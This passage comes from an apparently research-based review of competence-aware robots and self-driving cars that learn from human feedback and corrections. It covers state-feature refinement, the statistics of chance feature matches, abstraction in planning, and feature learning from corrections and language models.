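In the navigation task, the car that could add features chose the right level in 100% of the states it visited, with both drivers. It needed far fewer signals than a car with fixed features, and it added only features the drivers used. In the passing task, it chose the right level in all or nearly all visited states with each of the three drivers, after fewer than 50 signals. Refinement also improved the score over all states with every driver, so the car had learned something about states it had not yet visited.

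Basich and colleagues wanted to show that their method doesn't just add every available feature. They write that in both tasks, some of the unused features mattered to none of the drivers. Their detailed rules confirm this for the navigation task, where no driver cared about vehicles to the left or right. But in the passing task, each of the four extra features mattered to at least one driver, and they do not report which ones the car added. The evidence that the method ignored irrelevant features therefore comes from the navigation task.

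Each simulated car also had only one driver. The experiments show that the same method can find different features for different people, but they did not test whether it can do so when two people take turns in one car.

### Why the car gave up driving

The penalties in the simulation help explain why the car with fixed features so often settled on l0 in the passing task. They were the same as in the door example: 10 for taking control, 1 for supervising, 1 for each action and a further 10 for an override.

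Take the Cautious driver, and suppose that the three kinds of weather are equally likely and that half of the trips are at night. The driver then takes over on half of all trips. For simplicity, suppose also that passing the obstacle takes four actions and that an override ends the car's attempt. A car that ignores the weather expects an override with a probability of 0.5 at each action, so every supervised action has an expected cost of

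1 + 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.

The chance that the car is still driving halves with each action. In the car's model, the whole manoeuvre costs

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 ≈ 13.1

under supervision. Handing over at the start costs 11, so the car hands over in all weather.

This is right in snow, when the driver would have taken over at once, but wrong on a sunny day, when the manoeuvre would have cost only 8 under supervision and 4 without it. The weather stays the same throughout a trip, so if it didn't make the driver intervene at the first action, it won't at the next three. But a car that doesn't consider the weather treats the chance of intervention at each action as independent. With the weather and the time of day in its model, the car could eventually lower its average cost to 7.5 by driving alone on good days and handing over on bad ones.

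After the simulated car settled on l0, it kept making trips but received no more signals. In Basich and colleagues' plots of level-optimality against the number of signals, the car's results therefore form clusters at the far right, where the score varies with the conditions on each trip.

### Careless answers

Answers in the same state may conflict for reasons other than a missing feature. The refinement method can start a search in those cases too, so it matters whether a robot can tell the causes apart.

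The simplest alternative explanation for inconsistent feedback is that the person makes mistakes. Basich and colleagues allow for this by assuming a minimum consistency, ε, and they suggest giving people standard criteria for their answers. Mistakes delay a CAS in reaching level-optimality even when its model isn't missing any features. In the navigation task without hidden features, a driver with a consistency of 0.8 had to give roughly twice as many signals before the car reached level-optimality as a driver with a consistency of 0.9 or 1.

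Random mistakes should occur at about the same rate everywhere, whereas a missing feature produces "mistakes" that cluster in particular situations. If the robot can't sense what those situations have in common, it could still learn something by asking the same question twice. Suppose the delivery robot asks for approval at a closed door and then asks again before anything has changed. A person who answers correctly 95% of the time will give the same answer twice in

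0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 90.5%

of cases. A person who answers at random will do so in only 50%. Both can produce a log with equal numbers of approvals and refusals, but only the careful person agrees with themselves at each door.

Repeating questions would reveal a hidden reason even if it were missing from the robot's list of features. It would also annoy people, and some would repeat their first answer without thinking. The algorithm that Basich and colleagues published does not include this check.

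### People who are still learning about the robot

Someone who has just met a robot doesn't know what it can do, so they may refuse requests that they would approve a month later. In the log, their early answers then conflict with their later ones, whereas a missing feature keeps producing conflicts until the robot's model includes it.

Suppose the delivery robot has logged 20 answers at push doors. The person refused six of the first ten requests, then approved the last ten after watching the robot open a few doors. For a person with a consistency of 0.95, the probability of six errors in 20 answers is about 0.0003, so the likelihood test of 2021 would treat the log as evidence of conflict. The test doesn't use the order of the answers. A robot that compared the first half with the second would detect that the conflict had ended.

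Basich and colleagues propose a training phase at the start of deployment, in which people watch the robot and form accurate expectations. They also argue that if the robot's abilities don't change, a person's answers will eventually settle, so early errors make no difference in the limit. But if the robot needs to predict approval with a probability above 0.94, the person must give more than 100 answers before six early refusals stop mattering. Giving less weight to old answers would reduce that number.

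In one simulation, the driver began with a consistency of 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after each trip. The car reached level-optimality about as quickly as with a driver who had a fixed consistency of 0.9 or 1. But this driver learned very fast, making no errors from the fifth of 100 trips onward. The early errors were also random, whereas a real beginner is more likely to make systematic ones, such as refusing every manoeuvre near a cyclist until they have seen the car handle a few.

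A supervisor's gradual learning can also lead the robot to a false explanation. If the robot starts work in January and its supervisor has come to trust it by April, most of the refusals in the log will date from cold, dark days. Temperature may then seem to predict refusals very well. The robot could test this on the next cold day, but if it has started to hand over control in cold weather, it won't learn that the supervisor would now say yes.

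### Several people with different standards

Two people can each be consistent and still contradict each other. The natural check is to group the answers by person. If each person's answers are consistent, the feature missing from the robot's model is who is giving the feedback, rather than anything about the door or road.

In principle, the robot could treat the person's identity as an inactive feature and add it to its model. This works well if one person is simply stricter than the other, but less well if they react to the same feature in opposite ways. For example, the two safety drivers' correlations between feature 3 and the second type of override, 0.267 and −0.197, would largely cancel out in a shared log. Feature 3 and the driver's identity might then both fail to rank high on their own, as the side of the door and the day of the week did.

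Mahmud and colleagues' 2023 model, the contextual competence-aware system (CoCAS), includes each operator's state as well as their identity. An operator may be rested or tired, busy or available, and have a stable or unstable connection. The model also includes circumstances that affect everyone, such as the weather or the number of robots that need help. The feedback profile, the burden on the person and the result of a takeover all depend on these factors. Because the model includes the probability that an operator's state will change, the robot can plan to reach a difficult place when the right person is likely to be free.

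Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that can take an icy route to a valuable destination or a safe route to a lesser one. An expert operator can steer the robot over the ice, but an apprentice, like the robot, will probably slide into the water. Each operator is on duty half the time. A basic CAS averages over the two operators and estimates that human control succeeds on ice about half the time, so it always takes the safe route. A CoCAS takes the icy route when the expert is on duty.

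They also compared the models in two simulations. In the first, a drone had to photograph four places while its operator was available, partly available or busy. In the second, a delivery vehicle could ask for help from a local operator, who was sometimes busy, or from a remote one with an unreliable connection.

| Measure | CAS | CoCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Drone: level-optimality | 78% | 100% |
| Drone: reward before human costs | 260.0 | 212.6 |
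| Drone: human costs | 143.7 | 24.4 |
| Drone: total reward | 116.0 | 188.2 |
| Delivery, same weather and time of day throughout: level-optimality of actions taken | 100%, reached slowly | 100%, reached quickly |
| Delivery, changing weather and time of day: level-optimality of actions taken | Variable, as low as 70% | 100% |

The CoCAS drone did somewhat worse at photography but better overall, because it took up far less of its operator's time when that time was valuable. For the reward figures, Mahmud and colleagues gave every model complete information about its true competence in advance, so slow learning does not explain the gap. In the delivery task, the basic CAS also questioned the operators about twice as often as the CoCAS.

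These results show how much a robot's performance can suffer when it ignores the state of its operators, but they don't show that a robot could discover this problem for itself. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the robot can always observe which operators are available, how able they are and how good the connection is. They consider this reasonable for a company with a fleet of vehicles and a team of remote operators, since it could collect such information. It is harder to observe whether the driver of a private car is tired.

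The refinement method and the CoCAS could complement each other. In the 2022 navigation task, the car could add "vehicle behind" to its model, but by design its planner did not represent how added features change between places, so the car could react to a vehicle behind it but not estimate how likely one was at the next intersection. A CoCAS makes that kind of forecast about its operators, but its designers have to list the relevant circumstances.

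### Signals that come late or early

A CAS assigns each signal to the state and action in which it arrives. But people take time to react, so the car may already have left the state they are reacting to.

Suppose a driver objects to every left turn at a certain intersection, but half of the overrides register only when the car is on the next road. The log will show overrides for only half of the left turns, as if the driver's objection depended on some other, unknown condition. It will also show overrides on the next road, where the driver objected to nothing. The robot could detect the delay by pairing each override with the state one or two steps earlier and checking whether its predictions improve. U-Tree's branches could already use earlier observations in this way.

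Signals can also come early. A driver who sees a cyclist ahead may brake because they expect the car to pass too close, even though it has done nothing wrong yet. The log will then contain an override on an empty stretch of road. Pairing the signal with a later state doesn't help much, because the override prevented the action the driver was worried about. The robot has to infer what the driver thought it was about to do instead.

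Basich and colleagues left both kinds of timing error for future work. They mention uncertainty about when a signal applies, as well as feedback that concerns a past or future action. They also note that transferring control can be a complex process of indefinite length, which their model does not represent. For early signals, the 2023 dissertation *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* proposes a learning model based on what the person expects the system to do in the near future.

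### Reasons that no sensor records

A missing feature that is on the robot's list is hardest to tell apart from one that isn't. In the second case, the person is consistent, has finished learning about the robot, works alone and reacts promptly, but the answers still conflict and no recorded feature explains them.

The order of the answers may give the robot a clue if the hidden reason for them changes slowly. Suppose a car has no rear sensor, and its driver takes over whenever another vehicle is following. A vehicle may follow for several minutes, so the overrides will come in runs, whereas random mistakes would be scattered through the trip. The car can infer from a run that something lasted for several minutes, but not what it was. Fatigue would also produce runs, typically toward the end of a long drive.

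Runs and repeated questions can therefore show that something is missing from the robot's model. Later researchers tried to estimate more directly whether the features a robot knows can explain a person's correction.

A planner can also represent what it cannot observe by using a partially observable model, in which the robot keeps a belief that assigns a probability to each state it might be in. Basich and colleagues describe two obstacles to using such a model in a CAS. A robot that is unsure of its state can't tell which state a signal refers to. It is also unclear what competence means for a belief, since the best level of autonomy may differ between the possible states. In 2022 they suggested that competence could depend on what the robot observes instead of on its state. According to the 2023 dissertation, a CAS can be extended to partially observable settings in a well-defined way.

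Even then, a designer has to decide what the hidden variable is. A car can infer from an override that an unseen vehicle is probably behind it only if its model includes that possibility.

### The patent

The work on self-driving cars was partly a Nissan project, and Nissan researchers co-wrote the 2022 article. Nissan also applied for a patent, *Online State Space Refinement for Competence-Aware Systems* (2023), which is dated 30 November 2023 according to DRIVE's copy of the abstract. Just Auto, a trade publication, says the application covers methods for planning across several levels of autonomy, identifying discriminators, training feedback models and updating autonomy profiles. Basich, Witwicki and colleagues had applied for an earlier patent, *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making* (2021), whose abstract opens with the same words.

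The patent office granted the refinement patent, but sources give different dates. Patent Leaderboard's *Connor Basich* lists it as US patent 12344280, dated 1 July 2025. UMass Amherst, which shares the patent with Nissan North America, lists a patent with the same title among those issued to it between January and June 2026. The university may have listed the patent late, or it may mean a second patent with the same title.

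A patent protects a method whether or not anyone uses it. Neither the patent records nor the papers describe a car in regular service that adds features to its own model. The 2022 article reports only preliminary internal tests of a CAS on the prototype and only simulation tests of the refinement method.

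## What each added feature costs in states, labels and false matches

None of the published refinement experiments gave a robot more than six unused features to choose from. A robot in a real building could record far more, such as the floor, the hour, the noise level and everything the map contains about each door. A longer list is more likely to include the reason for the person's feedback, but it takes longer to search and contains more useless features that match the answers by chance. Each feature the robot adds to its model also makes planning harder and leaves fewer answers for each state.

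### More states to plan for

A feature with two values can double the number of states, so k such features can multiply it by 2ᵏ. In the 2022 navigation task, the car's planner left out five features with two values each and the weather, which had three. Adding all six would have given it 2⁵ × 3 = 96 times as many states. Adding only the two that the Cautious driver used, weather and time of day, would have given it 6 times as many.

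The number of states also depends on how widely the robot applies a new feature. A diagram in Basich and colleagues' 2022 article shows a robot splitting individual states. It starts with two states, splits one into two and later splits the other into four, which makes six. The pseudocode in the same article instead adds each feature to every state, which would turn the two states into 2 × 2 × 4 = 16.

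Suppose the delivery robot's model has 10,000 states, of which 200 are closed doors in different places. Each new feature has two values.

| Features added | Applied to every state | Applied to all closed doors | Applied to one closed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,200 | 10,001 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 11,400 | 10,007 |
| 10 | 10,240,000 | 214,600 | 11,023 |

In their 2021 campus model, Basich and colleagues attached the door features only to doors. The hour of the day was a global feature, so adding it could split every state, including those for open ground, into as many as 24.

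Splitting one door at a time keeps the model small but needs more answers. If the robot needs ten answers to discover that the opening direction matters at one door, it needs 2,000 to discover this separately at all 200. A robot that pools its answers across doors could discover it with ten. It could also combine the two approaches by using the feature to predict answers at every door but splitting a state in its planner only where the predictions differ.

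The door at a given location is always a push door or always a pull door, so if a state already includes the robot's location, half of the new states never occur. A planner that considers only states the robot can reach may ignore them. Weather and traffic can change at a given location, so they multiply the states the robot can reach.

### Fewer answers for each state

Suppose the robot has 40 answers about a type of door that the person should always approve, and the person is right 95% of the time. The robot then adds three useless two-valued features, which split this type of door into eight states. If the answers spread evenly, each state has five. The chance of at least one mistake among five answers is 23%, so in about two of the eight states the robot will see an approval rate of 80% or less. It may start asking for help there, although the person treats all eight states alike. A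 feedback profile that shares data between states reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

This trade-off is well known in reinforcement learning. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) separates two kinds of loss. Asymptotic bias is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, and overfitting is the extra loss from having too little. The paper proves that a smaller state representation lowers the risk of overfitting but may increase the bias. If the delivery robot's model merges push and pull doors, it will have a bias that remains however many answers people give. Separating red doors from blue ones only adds overfitting, which more answers can reduce.

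An experiment in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the best degree of merging between states depends on the amount of data. A simulated agent learned to cross a grid of four rooms, and a parameter controlled how strongly its representation merged the grid's states. With little data, the agent found a good policy fastest at a middle setting. After 1,000 episodes, an agent that merged no states had overtaken all the others, but it had learned less efficiently than the agent with the best setting. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours small representations, arguing that they help an agent generalise between problems of different sizes.

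This supports adding features late, as refinement does. But each added feature leaves the robot with less data per state, so it should wait before adding another.

### More sets to search

A discriminator may contain several features, so the robot has to search sets as well as single features. With 50 unused features there are

50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,875

sets of one, two or three. Allowing sets of four would bring the total to 251,175. For every set it considers, the robot has to train a feedback profile and test it. At one second per profile, 20,875 sets would take almost six hours, and each run of the method adds at most one of them.

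The published experiments avoided this extra work by ranking the features first. In July 2020, the robot trained a profile for only one candidate per run. A robot could compromise by keeping the ten highest-ranked features and testing every set of up to three, which makes 175 profiles. But the shortlist could still miss pairs such as the side of the door and the day of the week. With six features, a robot could test all 63 possible sets, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well the ranking works on a long list.

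### Features that match by chance

Suppose the robot has ten answers at closed doors, five approvals and five refusals. Take a useless feature that is on or off at random at each door. It separates the answers perfectly if it is on at every approved door and off at every refused one, or the other way round. The probability is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512 ≈ 0.2%.

With 10,000 independent features of this kind, the robot should expect about 20 perfect matches, all of them meaningless.

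Sets of features are much more likely than single features to match the answers by chance. Three two-valued features divide the doors into eight groups, and a profile that can learn any rule will fit the answers perfectly as long as no group contains both an approval and a refusal. With ten answers, this happens by chance about 4.8% of the time. The table gives the expected number of these false matches.

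| Answers, half of them approvals | Among 10,000 single features | Among the 20,875 sets from 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 950 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

In the earlier comparison of when to start a search, the 2021 likelihood test flagged a state after only three approvals and three refusals. With six answers, a useless feature has a 3% chance of matching perfectly, so a list of 50 useless features will contain one or two perfect matches on average. The older minimum of 30 visits delayed the search but made chance matches much less likely.

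When candidate features are correlated, false matches come in groups. Suppose the 10,000 features are really 100 independent ones, each recorded in 100 nearly identical forms. The expected number of false matches after ten answers is still 20, but there is an 82% chance of none and an 18% chance of 100 or more.

A candidate that correlates with the person's real reason is harder to eliminate. If it agrees with the real reason at 95% of doors, it will match 10 error-free answers 60% of the time and 30 answers 21% of the time. If it agrees at every door the robot visits, as colour did with size in one building on the simulated campus, more answers from those doors won't eliminate it.

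Because people make mistakes, the robot should not require a feature to match every answer. With 5% random errors, the true reason fits all of ten answers only 60% of the time. If the robot tolerates one mismatch, the true reason passes 91% of the time, but the expected number of false matches among 10,000 features rises from 20 to about 215. Collecting more answers helps with both problems. With 30 answers and three mismatches allowed, the true reason passes 94% of the time and the expected number of false matches is below 0.1.

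### Held-out answers and corrections

Testing a profile on held-out answers works well for a single candidate, but less well when the robot tests many candidates on the same answers. Suppose the robot holds out five approvals and five refusals. The 2021 rule requires a Matthews coefficient above 0.5, which here means at least eight correct predictions. A profile that guesses at random passes 5.5% of the time. If the robot tests five such profiles and keeps the best, the chance that the best one passes is about 25%, and with 20 profiles it is 68%.

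In the 2021 algorithm, Basich and colleagues divide the log into only two parts, so the robot has to use the same held-out answers to choose the best candidate and to decide whether it is good enough. In July 2020 the robot had only one candidate, so this problem did not arise. A third set of answers, used only for the final decision, would solve it but would leave fewer answers for training.

A multiple-testing correction raises the standard of evidence as the number of candidates grows. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated chance of a false match by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance below 5% with 20,875 sets, the robot could accept a set only if the probability of its matching by chance was below about 0.0000024. A single feature would have to match 20 answers perfectly, and a set of three about 26. Doubling the number of candidates requires only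 about one more answer.

Bonferroni is too strict when many candidates are near-copies of each other. The robot could instead shuffle the recorded answers among the doors at random, repeat the whole search and record the best candidate's score. Doing this many times would give the range of best scores that luck alone can produce with this list. But searching 20,875 sets for each of 1,000 shuffles would require about 21 million profiles.

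The published algorithm includes neither correction, but a designer could add them. Basich and colleagues designed the validation step in July 2020 to allow additional requirements. A designer could also set a higher standard for features that create more states. No statistical correction would reject a feature that really predicts the person's answers but isn't the reason for them.

The robot has one advantage over a general reinforcement learner, which must act on a representation to find out how good it is. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) analyses an agent that has several candidate representations, at least one of them correct. The measure is regret, the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for a correct representation. According to *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an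 earlier algorithm achieves regret of order

√|Φ| × T^(2/3),

where |Φ| is the number of candidates and T is the number of steps. With 20,875 candidates instead of one, this formula requires about 3 million times as many steps for the same guaranteed average loss. The delivery robot's position is far better, because every answer in its log tests all the recorded features at once.

The theory also assumes that one of the candidates is correct. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020) likewise considers a set of feature maps, one of which fully fits the problem. With human feedback, a robot can't assume that its list contains the person's reason. If the reason is missing, any feature that matches the feedback is either a proxy for it or a coincidence.

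### Splitting only where the plan needs it

Planning researchers have looked for ways to make a model finer without paying for every possible state. In 2024, Forghieri, Castel and colleagues, in *Progressive State Space Disaggregation for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming*, described a planner that starts with all states in one region and repeats two steps:

1. It updates the estimated value of each region until the estimates change by no more than a chosen tolerance, ε.
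2. It calculates one update for every individual state and splits any region whose states now differ by more than ε.

When the planner stops, its error in the value of any state is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount per step. Forghieri and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 for their random test problems, which gives a bound of 2 on the error in values that could be as high as 100.

The table compares the method's average solving time, in seconds, with those of two standard algorithms. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of every state, while policy iteration alternates between evaluating a plan and improving it.

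| Problem | Value iteration | With progressive splitting | Policy iteration | With progressive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500 states, 1% of transitions possible | 113.3 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Random, 500 states, 65% of transitions possible | 1,915.4 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Two linked queues, 12,544 states | 41.5 | 18.8 | 4,211 | 995 |
| Four rooms, 324 states | 10.3 | 14.2 | 47 | 10 |

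The largest gains are over value iteration on random problems, where ordinary policy iteration was already fast. In the four rooms, splitting made value iteration slower. The value of a position there depends on its distance from the exit, so the planner can merge only positions at the same distance. The worst case is a single line of states leading to an exit. Each round then separates just one more state, and the method can take longer than ordinary value iteration. A delivery robot also has to find a short path to a goal, so its problem may resemble the four rooms more than the random problems. Forghieri and colleagues name such problems as a priority for further work.

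Klößner and colleagues more directly compare splitting one state with adding a whole variable. Both of their planners used counterexample-guided refinement to build a simplified model, which then guided a search for the best plan. One planner split a single abstract state at each step, while the other added a complete variable, which made its model grow exponentially. They tested both on 180 planning tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task.

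The local splits gave better guidance. The planner that used them examined fewer states than the other planner in 42 tasks and more in 21, although its models were much smaller. In the Blocksworld tasks, it never built more than about 3,000 abstract states, while the other planner often exceeded 100,000. But it solved 92 tasks overall, against 95 for the other planner, because it spent over 90% of its time finding a new plan after each split.

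That bottleneck should matter less for a robot learning from people. The 2021 campus robot added only four features in 200 episodes, so it could replan after each one. Local splits should therefore keep their advantage, provided the robot still pools its answers when it looks for a feature. But neither planning method can find the missing feature, because both need a detailed model that already contains it.

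### When a split makes a bound worse

A finer model can be less accurate than a coarse one. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues found examples of this in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes* (2013), after setting out to prove that it couldn't happen.

One of their examples has three states, each with a reward of 1 per step. From any of them, the agent stays within the group with probability 0.7 and leaves for good with probability 0.3, so each state is worth 1/0.3 = 3.33. A planner that merges all three gets exactly this value, because it represents any difference between merged states as an interval and these states all have the same chance of staying.

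Suppose the planner now splits off state 3. States 1 and 2 differ in how often they lead to state 3 and to each of two exits, so the planner needs several probability intervals, which it treats as independent. The chance of leaving from states 1 and 2 is 0.3, but the intervals allow anything from 0.25 to 0.35, so the planner can only bound the value of these states between 2.89 and 3.89. The other two ways of splitting the group also widen the bounds. Tagorti and colleagues prove that splitting can't widen interval bounds if every action is deterministic.

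A CAS uses average probabilities instead of intervals, but splitting states can still make its value estimates less accurate, even when no transition is random. In a version of their other example, 99 of 100 states are worth 1 and one is worth 0. A planner that merges all 100 has an average error of about 0.02. Suppose it separates ten states, including the worthless one, from the rest. Nine of the ten form a chain that leads to the other 90, but the planner uses only the average probabilities for the group, a one-in-ten chance of reaching the 90 and a one-in-ten chance of ending with nothing. It therefore values all ten states at 0.5, and the average error rises to 0.05. A further split that isolates the worthless state would remove the error.

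Tagorti and colleagues call their finding "odd but not crucial" from a practical perspective, and leave open how often it matters. A robot that adds one feature at a time could run into the same problem if the first feature groups a few refused doors with many approved ones and only the second separates them. After the first addition, the robot might predict the person's answers better but estimate route costs worse. The validation step would not detect this, because it tests only how well the robot predicts the answers.

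## Asking a person or a language model what is missing, 2020 to 2026

A robot that searches a long list of features finds many false matches, but a short list may not contain the person's reason. Asking a person or a language model can avoid both problems, because the answer may name a feature that is not on any list. Researchers developed most of these methods for robots that learn a person's preferences from physical corrections or demonstrations. Some newer methods ask a language model first and ask the person only if the model's answer is uncertain.

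### Learning a goal from a push

Unlike a CAS, which is given its costs at the start and learns what a person will permit, a robot that learns from corrections has to learn the costs. For example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table but holds it higher than the person would like. The person pushes the arm down, and the robot treats the push as evidence about what matters to them.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, write the cost of a path x as a weighted sum of features:

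C(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + …

Each Φ is a total along the path, such as the summed distance between the cup and the table, and each θ is a weight that the robot must learn. After a push, the robot estimates how the person wanted the whole path to bend. It then changes the weights so that the bent path becomes cheaper:

new θ = θ − η(Φ(bent path) − Φ(old path)),

where η sets the size of the step.

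A push has a direction and a strength, so it can carry more information than a refusal. But this rule assumes the robot's features include the person's reason for pushing. If the robot's only feature is the distance from the table and the person turns the cup upright, the push will probably also change the cup's height a little. The robot then learns a preference about height that the person doesn't have. In one of Bobu and colleagues' examples, this made the arm's path oscillate.

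### How well the known features explain a correction

To detect this problem, Bobu and colleagues use a common model of imperfect human choice. The probability that the person gives input u is

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−βC(u)) / Σ exp(−βC(u′)),

where the sum runs over all the inputs u′ that the person could have given. (For continuous inputs it is an integral.) Inputs that lead to cheap paths are more probable, and β determines how much more. If β is 0, the person acts at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the cheapest option.

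Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the weights, using Bayes' rule:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β).

Suppose a person can guide the arm along four paths, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 3 under one setting of the weights.

| β | Probability of choosing the path that costs 0 | Probability of choosing the path that costs 2 |
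|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

If the person chooses the cheapest path, a high β fits best. If they choose the path that costs 2, the best fit is a β of 0. The robot repeats this for every setting of the weights. When β is low for all of them, no combination of known features explains what the person did, and the robot can raise a flag. (The weights must have a fixed overall size for this to work, because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same predictions.)

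The refinement algorithm for a CAS has no such step, but the same model of choice also fits approvals. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, a person who is right 95% of the time has a β of about 2.9. For the log with 11 approvals and 9 refusals at "closed door", the best estimate of β is only 0.2. A person who tossed a coin would produce a similar figure, so a low β is ambiguous in the same way as an approval rate. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. The method therefore can't rule out other causes of inconsistency, such as carelessness or fatigue.

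### Estimating β from a single push

The full calculation is too slow while somebody is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues derived a faster estimate for corrections:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on their effort. The estimate is low if the person put in much more effort than they needed to change the known features by that amount.

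Suppose k = 3, λ = 1 and the robot knows only the distance from the table. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways has a squared size of 9.25, compared with 9 for a push straight down. The difference of 0.25 gives β̂ = 3/(2 × 0.25) = 6. If the person instead pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, the squared size is 25, the difference is 16, and β̂ falls to 3/(2 × 16), or about 0.09. The sideways effort changed nothing that the robot can measure, so the person probably wanted something else.

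One push provides this evidence, whereas a robot that receives only approvals and refusals needs several answers before it can detect a conflict. But the robot needs a standard for which values of β̂ are low, so Bobu and colleagues calibrated their estimates with pushes from people whose aim they knew. The robot compares each new β̂ with the estimates from those pushes to estimate the probability p that its features explain the new push, then multiplies the change in the weights by p.

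### Tests with demonstrations and corrections

Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
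| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, but standing in a different place | No | Low β from some demonstrations; from others, high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

In the third case, some paths led away from both the person and the laptop, so a known feature explained them by coincidence. Door colour and door size caused the same difficulty on the simulated campus. The robot's confidence fell again when it combined all 12 demonstrations, because other people had ignored the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such coincidences to become more common as robots know more features, since a large set will nearly always contain something that explains a single demonstration.

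The fourth case shows that two people can agree on a feature's name and still mean different things by it. The robot added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so its best path went down to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the arm gradually, which seemed more natural to them, but the robot treated this as a mistake.

In a separate test, 12 more people each corrected the arm's movement once. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they wanted to change. When the model lacked that feature, their pushes still altered the features it did include, which would have misled a robot that learned from every push.

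A final study with 12 participants compared a robot that estimated β with one that kept it fixed. Estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the one the person wanted when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β, but they did not rate its understanding of the task significantly higher.

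The robot in this study learned less from pushes it couldn't explain, but it did not find out what they meant. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone might instead stop and ask for clarification.

### Demonstrating the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) turned this suggestion into a method called FERL. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature with feature traces. In each trace, the person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, so that its value falls along the way. To teach "too close to the laptop", the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

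A neural network φ learns to assign each state a value between 0 and 1. It learns from pairs of states, using the model

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one. The network also learns that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. Ten traces of 39 states each provide 7,410 ordered pairs for training, or 741 per trace. Comparing the starts with each other and the ends with each other adds another 90 pairs.

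The robot then adds φ to its features with a weight of zero, updates that weight using the earlier push that it couldn't explain, and plans a new path. This robot builds its new feature, whereas a CAS chooses one from a list.

FERL still depends on what the robot can measure. In the experiments, the robot's raw data included the positions of its joints and of the objects around it. A person could teach it the distance from a laptop only because that data included the laptop's position. The delivery robot couldn't learn about black ice from any number of traces if its sensors couldn't tell ice from wet ground.

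Bobu and colleagues also found it hard to train the network on raw positions and orientations together because of accidental correlations, so they used only one kind of data for each feature. Someone therefore had to know which kind was relevant, which is a substantial hint.

### How well people taught features

An expert first taught the physical arm six features. With ten traces, the network reproduced most of them well, even in states far from the traces. It learned only the rough shape of the most complex feature, which penalised moving between two objects.

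Bobu and colleagues also compared FERL with a method that learns the whole cost function from demonstrations of the task. In each of three tasks, the robot had to learn one unknown feature and combine it with two known ones. FERL's estimate of the person's preferences was more accurate at every amount of data. A demonstration shows only a good path, but a feature trace can start in a bad place, such as directly above the laptop, so the robot can learn what to avoid.

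In the user study, 12 people taught features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse. After practising with one feature, they provided ten traces for each of three others: the distance from the table, the distance from a laptop, and a feature that kept the arm away from a person, especially in front of them. The errors in the learned features were much smaller than those of untrained networks and did not differ significantly from those of expert-taught features (p = 0.096). This doesn't show that the users taught as well as experts, and Bobu and colleagues expect some loss of quality. A robot using the participants' features still learned preferences more accurately than one using the method based on expert demonstrations.

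All 12 participants had a technical background, and 11 were men. More importantly, the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore shows that people can teach a feature they already have in mind. It does not show that someone who has just pushed a robot away can identify the feature that made them push it.

Many of the delivery robot's features would also be awkward to teach this way. A person can teach "close to the stairs" by guiding the robot away from a staircase, since closeness decreases gradually along the way, but there is no gradual change between a pull door and a push door. Bobu and colleagues note that people may find discontinuous features cumbersome to teach and may not know how to demonstrate abstract ones such as comfort.

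In a later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people teach the robot each feature separately before it learns how to combine them. The robot no longer needs a correction it can't explain to start learning a feature, so the method relies on people knowing in advance what matters to them.

### Language models that select features from a description

A sentence can be easier to give than ten traces. In Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, a person describes a task and a language model decides which features it needs. The method, called LGA, has three steps:

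1. Software converts the camera image into a list of objects and their properties.
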